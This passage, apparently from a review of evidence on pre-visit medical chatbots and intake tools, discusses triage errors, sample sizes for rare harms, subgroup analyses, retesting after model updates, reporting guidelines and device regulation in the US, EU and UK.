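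Newer models still miss some emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that wasn't urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. Even for ChatGPT-5.5, the confidence interval for this error rate runs from about 3% to 19%.

Some of the Mount Sinai findings don't depend on how the researchers scored urgency. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when a user mentions suicidal thoughts, but the banner appeared in only 4 of 14 such cases. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 versions of the case without test results and in none of the 16 that included normal results. A tool that checks only the patient's answers for signs of danger could also miss emergencies while rating its confidence as high.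 In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 emergencies they under-rated, so a clinic couldn't find those cases by reviewing the answers with low confidence ratings.

### What no events in 100 chats can prove

No physician stopped any of the 100 AMIE chats for safety. If the true rate of stops is p, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent chats is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is:

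(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or one chat in 33. The shortcut is to divide three by the number of chats, which statisticians call the rule of three. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, the same calculation gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995 chats

That assumes no event occurs. One event raises the requirement to about 4,700 chats, and two raise it to about 6,300. Researchers should plan for some events, because a tool with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 would have only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 chats without an event.

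The upper limit also applies only to the events that observers were looking for. The AMIE supervisors were to stop a chat if the patient asked to stop, or if they saw an immediate risk of harm, serious distress caused by the chat or potential for clinical harm. They couldn't see whether a patient lay awake that night or decided on the day to skip the appointment. If observers notice only half of the events, the upper limit doubles to about 6%.

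The result shows even less about emergencies, because clinic staff had already screened out patients who seemed to need emergency care. To show that a tool misses fewer than 5% of emergencies, researchers would need 59 emergencies without a miss. If one chat in 100 involves an emergency, that takes about 5,900 chats. Researchers can test emergencies much faster with written cases and actors, but these tests show only what the tool advises, not whether a frightened person acts on it.

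Comparing two groups takes far more patients. If 1 in 1,000 control patients gets urgent care too late, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The Sichuan trial, with 17,676 visits, would have been too small. Very rare harms still matter for tools with many users. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* puts daily users of ChatGPT Health at about 40 million, citing OpenAI. That figure probably covers everyone who asks ChatGPT about health, since OpenAI told Medical Economics that only a limited number of people had access to ChatGPT Health. At that scale, a harm to one user in 100,000 would affect 400 people a day, and ruling out a harm that common would take about 300,000 chats without a case.

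### Who was missing

The limit of 3% applies to patients like those in the AMIE study, who needed a computer, English as their main language and an account on the clinic's patient portal. Over half said they were extremely confident filling in medical forms on their own. The study included about 25 Black patients, in a clinic where about half of all urgent care patients were white. No events among 25 people is compatible with a rate of up to 11%, and for the roughly eight Hispanic patients the limit is 31%. The study provides no limit for patients who read little English.

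Google's trial, which enrolled English speakers through an Android app, had a similar gap. Tan and colleagues analysed whether users' age, sex and type of visit were related to feeling well prepared, but did not analyse education, income or literacy. This analysis also can't show who gained most from the structured tool, because people who felt prepared might have felt the same with the plain chatbot.

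The PreA trial reached a much wider group by recruiting in waiting rooms and letting patients speak their answers. Of the 2,332 people assessed, 92% were randomised. About 15% had no more than primary schooling, and 37% had incomes below 2,000 yuan a month. But the trial still required a phone and excluded people with psychological disorders. Its subgroup results, including the lack of a gain in attentiveness among better-off patients, show who benefited but not who was harmed, because the trial did not count harms.

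Some patients may be unable to use a tool without voice input or a reliable connection. When Li and colleagues piloted their chatbot in China, 12 of 20 patients preferred to speak, mainly those who were older or read poorly. In mountainous areas, only four of ten people could finish a consultation before engineers adapted the software to weak networks. Tools also need separate testing in each language. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* examined advice in Japanese and found that a model kept under-rating symptoms that should have been warning signs, even after the researchers had made its answers more consistent.

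Research on question prompt lists offers little guidance on literacy and language. Many lists assume a fair level of health literacy, but Hua and colleagues cite a national assessment in which 36% of American adults had basic health literacy or less. People who read poorly might gain less from a list, but the pooled results are averages across all participants, so they can't show whether this happens.

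People who never use a tool can also be harmed. If a hospital shortens all appointments because AI summaries save a minute each, a patient who couldn't use the chatbot gets the shorter appointment without the summary. An evaluation should therefore follow non-users in clinics that adopt a tool.

### Planning subgroup analyses that readers can believe

Small subgroups often produce striking differences by chance. In the ChatGPT Health test, the tool under-rated the version of the diabetic emergency that included test results in four of eight answers for Black patients and one of eight for white patients. A gap at least that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. Over all the clear cases, the under-rating rates were 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients, and the interval for the difference runs from about 8 points lower for Black patients to 14 points higher.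 Confirming a gap of 2.7 points would take about 2,800 independent answers for each group. The test provides little evidence for or against bias.

Before the trial, researchers should name a few subgroups, give a reason for each, and say how they expect the tool's effect to differ. Tao and colleagues chose their subgroups in advance but divided patients in eight ways. Even if a tool worked equally well for everybody, eight independent tests at the usual 5% level would find at least one false difference about a third of the time. For a preparation tool, reading ability, main language and age would be enough, since there are good reasons to expect each to matter.

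The analysis then has to compare the effects with each other. Suppose a tool raises a rating by 0.5 points among younger patients (0.3 to 0.7) and by 0.3 among older ones (−0.1 to 0.7). Only the first result is statistically significant, but the difference of 0.2 between them could easily be chance. Detecting a real difference between subgroups takes a much larger trial. If a share f of the patients belongs to one subgroup, the number needed in each arm is:

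n = (15.68 / d²) × 1 / (f × (1 − f))

Here d is the difference between the two subgroups' effects, in standard deviations. To detect a difference of 0.27, a trial split evenly between the subgroups needs about 860 patients in each arm, four times the 215 needed to detect an overall effect of that size. If only one patient in ten reads poorly, the trial needs about 2,400 in each arm. Recruiting more poor readers until they make up half the trial brings the number back to 860.

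Some harms are too rare for this kind of test, so a trial should report the number of events in each subgroup and the upper 95% confidence limit on their rate. If 300 tool users who read poorly had no missed emergencies, that limit would be about 1%. The report should also compare participants by age, language and reading ability with everyone who had an appointment, including people who declined or never opened the tool.

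## What should be tested before a tool is released and after its model changes?

Developers should test a pre-visit tool first on simulated patients, then with people acting out written cases, then with real patients under supervision, and finally in a randomised trial. They should keep monitoring it after release. When the model behind the tool changes, they should always repeat the cheap early tests, but they should repeat the trial only if the new version behaves differently enough to put the old result in doubt.

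| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients | Common faults, such as never asking about non-prescription medicines | How real people describe their symptoms | No miss in at least 59 emergencies, in each language the tool offers |
| People using written cases | Whether people give the tool what it needs and understand its replies | What they do when their own health is at stake | Users judge urgency at least as well as people using their usual sources |
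| Supervised use with real patients | Faults that real histories expose, and whether clinicians read the summary | Whether the tool helps, or is safe without a supervisor | Serious events stay below a limit set beforehand, on one fixed version |
| Randomised trial | The effect on patients, including those with wrong summaries | Very rare harms, and the effect of later versions | A gain in the primary outcome, with any loss from wrong summaries inside a preset limit |
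| Monitoring in routine use | Rare harms and changes over time | What caused a change, unless some patients go without the tool | The tool stays in use only while error rates stay within limits |

These conditions are a proposal, and the limits depend on the clinic. The 59 is the number needed to rule out a miss rate of 5% or more.

### What simulated patients can find

A simulated patient is usually a second language model that plays a scripted illness and answers the tool's questions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care* reports a test of a triage chatbot in more than 30,000 simulated conversations. The chatbot chose the right medical flowchart about 84% of the time, then followed the steps with over 99% accuracy. With that many conversations, chance shifts the 84% by less than half a point. Because the two steps were scored separately, the developers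 can see that nearly all the errors come from choosing the flowchart.

That precision applies only to patients who talk like the simulated ones, and Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients were a poor guide to real people. Evaluators can therefore use simulation to reject a tool but not to approve one.

Developers can also overestimate how well a tool works if they tune it on the cases they later use to judge it. To avoid this with PreA, Tao and colleagues generated 600 patient profiles based on real cases, then used 300 to improve the chatbot and kept the other 300 for the final comparison between versions. Five clinicians checked that all the profiles were medically plausible. The team had also asked 120 patients and carers and 89 health workers to try to provoke harmful or biased answers.

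### PCP-Bot: people playing patients

Rao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PCP-Bot*, tested a voice chatbot that runs on GPT-4o, interviews patients before a primary care visit and writes a summary for the doctor. Trained researchers with no medical background played the patients in 30 conversations based on ten invented cases. Ten practising doctors then rated the summaries on five-point scales, and the average scores were 3.99 for usefulness, 4.07 for relevance and 3.88 for comprehensiveness.

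Physicians tended to rate longer summaries as more useful (a correlation of 0.39). The typical summary had 148 words, which takes over half a minute to read, while specialists in the PreA trial spent 15 seconds on theirs. Physicians may have less time to read in a clinic than in a rating study, so the preference for longer summaries might not hold there.

The abstract describes the rate of invented content as low, at 0.51, but doesn't give a unit. If the figure is a percentage of statements, the rate is close to negligible. But it could also mean 0.51 invented statements per summary, or about one for every two patients, which isn't low. A developer needs to know which it is before deciding whether to move to real patients.

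The actors also knew their cases, whereas Joan doesn't know that her ibuprofen matters, so she leaves it out. A script can reproduce this omission by telling the actor to mention the drug only if the tool asks about medicines bought without a prescription. The physicians never saw a patient, so their ratings can't show whether a summary would have led them to the right diagnosis.

*Multilingual Evaluation of a Large Language Model-Based Primary Care Chatbot*, a follow-up study, shows why each language needs its own test. In it, 31 bilingual people acted out five cases with PCP-Bot, first in English and then in Mandarin, Spanish or Hindi. Both the conversations and the summaries were worse in Spanish than in English, while in Mandarin only the conversations were worse. Hindi showed no gap, but only ten people spoke it, so the study could have missed a moderate one. Because English always came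 first, practice may also have improved the results in the other languages.

### A chatbot, a form and a hidden clinician

Li, Tauseef and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Information Gathering by Chatbots, Questionnaires, and Humans*, studied conditions closer to real use. They recruited 45 patients with new symptoms in the waiting room of a walk-in clinic near Toronto and randomly assigned them to answer the same 15 questions through a fixed questionnaire (13 patients), a GPT-4 chatbot (16), or a clinician who typed while posing as a chatbot (16). All the patients believed they were talking to software.

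Two researchers judged whether each answer was clear, detailed, informative and relevant. After any follow-up questions, 79.7% of answers were satisfactory with the questionnaire, 88.2% with GPT-4 and 92.1% with the clinician. Only the difference between the clinician and the questionnaire was statistically significant, and the analysis overstated its certainty by treating several answers from the same patient as independent.

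GPT-4 followed up unsatisfactory answers less often than the clinician did, in 8 of 37 cases compared with 22 of 41, although its instructions told it to follow up vague answers. When the answer was unclear, it followed up in 1 of 20 cases. One patient reported brown patches on the face and a loss of balance after a car accident. GPT-4 asked how long both had lasted, and the patient answered "2 years". A summary based on that chat would give two unrelated problems the same start date.

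GPT-4 got satisfactory answers about medicines from 15 of 16 patients, compared with 7 of 13 for the questionnaire. But the researchers had no record to check the answers against, so they could have marked Joan's answer as satisfactory if she had named her blood pressure tablet and its dose but left out the ibuprofen. The study also didn't test how well software summarises, because a medical resident wrote the summaries that went to the doctors.

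### A trial result belongs to one version

Tao and colleagues froze PreA before they enrolled the first patient, so their results apply to that version. Basu calls such a deployment "time-locked and model-locked", because the same design on a newer model could do better or worse. A hospital can freeze its own instructions to the model, but it can't require OpenAI to keep GPT-4o mini available indefinitely.

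In the AMIE study, Brodeur and colleagues paused recruitment as planned after ten patients so that staff could review all the data, including the transcripts. That pause is worth copying, but the review covered only the first model. The researchers switched to a faster model after 50 chats, expecting only a minimal loss of performance.

The study was too small to check that expectation. With about 49 patients on each model, it could reliably detect only a gap of about 28 percentage points or more in diagnostic accuracy. The safety result is also weaker for each model separately, because no safety stops in 50 chats is compatible with a true rate as high as nearly 6%, about twice the upper limit for all 100 chats.

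Users of commercial chatbots may not know when the underlying model has changed. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* warns that the model behind a chatbot's name can change over time. A trial that gives patients a public chatbot for six months may therefore test two or three different models. Researchers can catch some of these changes by running the same 20 or so cases every week and looking for a sudden shift in the answers.

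### What to rerun after an update

The first thing to rerun is a fixed set of scripted cases with traps in them. Several of the best traps come from mistakes that tools have already made:

- a non-prescription medicine that the patient mentions only if asked
- a patient who opens with "I think it's nerves"
- a warning sign that comes up in passing near the end
- two unrelated problems that began at different times
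- a vague answer such as "the pill", which GPT-4 should have queried more often in Toronto
- an operation with a date in the recent past, which AMIE once took to be in the future

Developers should keep some of the cases secret from the people who tune the tool, and run both versions on every case. Suppose both versions pass about 90% of the traps, but they disagree on 11% of them. The number of cases needed to rule out a drop of more than five points is then:

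n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.11 / 0.05² ≈ 345

Testing the two versions on different cases would take about 565 for each.

Evaluators can next check for summary errors by having both versions summarise the same stored conversations with real patients. A clinician who doesn't know which version wrote which summary can then mark invented and missing facts. If 300 new summaries contain no serious invention, the true rate is probably below 1%. This tests only the writing of summaries. A new model would have asked different questions, so the scripted cases have to test the questioning.

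Evaluators can also use the stored conversations to decide when a new trial is needed. Suppose the original trial found that the tool raised the share of correct diagnoses by 4 percentage points. If the old and new summaries lead with a different diagnosis in 2% of conversations, those changes can remove at most 2 of the 4 points. If they differ in 10%, the changes could eliminate the gain, so the trial result no longer applies to the new version. This assumes that clinicians would treat both versions alike, which may be false if the new version's summaries are more persuasive.

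Each updated version should always be compared with the version used in the trial. Five updates that each change 2% of the leading diagnoses could all pass when compared with the previous version, yet together they might change 10%. Some changes call for a new trial regardless of how many diagnoses change, such as adding diagnoses to a summary that used to contain only a history, or offering the tool to a group of patients that the trial excluded.

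### Is retesting worth the delay?

Delaying a better model also harms patients. In the earlier invented example of anchoring, a right leading diagnosis adds 4 percentage points to clinicians' accuracy and a wrong one removes 10. If an update cuts wrong leading diagnoses from 25% to 15%, the tool's net benefit rises from 0.5 to 1.9 points. A hospital group with 10,000 patients a month would then make 140 fewer correct diagnoses for each month it delayed the update, or about 70 fewer during a two-week retest and 1,680 fewer during a year-long trial.

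A bad update that made the tool 2 points worse and went unnoticed for a year would cause 2,400 lost diagnoses. If tests always caught the bad updates and all the others were as good as the one above, the two-week retest would prevent more lost diagnoses than it caused by delaying good updates once more than about 3% of updates were bad. Holding back every update for a trial would do so only if more than about 41% were bad.

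A short retest is easy to justify before every update, but a full trial usually isn't. If a version passes the retest but reaches the trigger, a random half of patients can get it while the other half keep the old one. That way, half the patients don't have to wait for the new version, and the two versions can be compared. If about 80% of diagnoses are right to begin with, detecting a gain of 1.4 points would take about 12,800 patients per version, which this hospital group would see in under three months. A clinic with 300 patients a month can't do that and would have to rely on results from elsewhere.

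### What the reporting guidelines cover

Reporting guidelines are checklists of what researchers should include when they write up a study. Five are relevant here:

| Guideline | Kind of study | What researchers should report |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-AI | Protocols for trials of AI | Details of the AI and its use, before the trial starts |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials of AI | Version, inputs and outputs, skills that users need, errors |
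| DECIDE-AI | Early, small-scale clinical use | Safety, how people work with the system, changes made during the study |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Developing, tuning or evaluating language models | Tuning, prompts, outputs, updating |
| CHART | Evaluations of chatbots' health advice | Model version and last update, dates of use, prompts and full replies |

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* sets out CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the standard checklist for trials. Researchers often leave out the items that matter most when a model changes. In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) checked 74 reports of generative AI trials and found that 23% fully reported the version, including whether it changed during the trial. Only 27% gave the hidden instructions to the model,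 which CONSORT-AI doesn't request. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, an older review of 65 AI trials, also found the version consistently under-reported.

Parts of the checklist fit pre-visit tools badly because its writers had other kinds of AI in mind. One item covers the handling of poor-quality input, such as a blurred scan. For an intake tool, poor input would be an incomplete story like Joan's. None of the 72 reports to which the item applied covered it fully. Ko and colleagues also found that all 23 reports on tools for clinicians explained how the output fed into decisions, but only 6 of the 38 reports on tools for patients and the public did.

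CHART is the closest match in subject, but it does not cover randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*). Huo and colleagues plan extensions and suggest that researchers meanwhile combine CHART with the guideline for their study design.

Researchers testing a pre-visit tool should report some things that the CONSORT-AI items don't specifically cover, such as which AI tools the control patients used and how many summaries clinicians opened. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should report the results of any analysis of the AI's errors, but if they did no such analysis, they only have to explain why. In a trial of an intake tool, they should always count the wrong summaries. Following a checklist doesn't make the evidence sufficient, because a trial with 25 patients can satisfy every item.

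### What regulators require

In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, whether a tool is regulated as a medical device depends mainly on the purpose its maker declares. A general chatbot usually isn't, even when Joan asks it about her breathlessness, but a company that sells the same model as an aid to diagnosis has to follow the medical device rules. Basu notes that PreA's developers intend it to become a regulated device.

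The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software that helps patients ask their doctor suitable questions as patient education, so a simple preparation tool probably needs no review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians, as long as they can check the basis for the advice, but this exemption doesn't cover advice for patients. A product like AMIE, which gives patients possible diagnoses, would therefore probably need the FDA's permission. For a moderate-risk device, the maker usually has to show that it is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale or, if there isn't one, that its benefits outweigh its risks. Neither route automatically requires a randomised trial.

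Since 2022, American law has also let makers ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future changes and the tests that each new version must pass. A fixed set of test cases with preset limits would suit such a plan. Replacing the whole underlying model might be too large a change for the plan to cover.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least to class IIa, the lower of two medium-risk classes. An intake tool that suggests diagnoses fits this description, but a list of questions probably doesn't. Before sale, an independent certification body must assess the maker's evidence, including a clinical evaluation. After release, the maker must collect data and refer significant changes back to that body. The EU's AI Act adds duties such as risk management and human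 oversight, but those for medical devices had not begun to apply in 2026.

Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, which put much of this software in the lowest class and let makers certify it themselves. Makers must also monitor their devices after sale, under rules that became stricter in June 2025. In the NHS in England, safety standards require the developer and the hospital to each keep a log of hazards. The EU and the UK were working on changes to their device rules in 2026, so the classes may change.

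None of these rules sets a minimum accuracy for pre-visit summaries or specifically requires a test of what clinicians do when a summary is wrong. A hospital that wants that evidence has to ask for it when it buys the tool. The contract should also require notice before the model changes and access to the old version for long enough to compare it with the new one.
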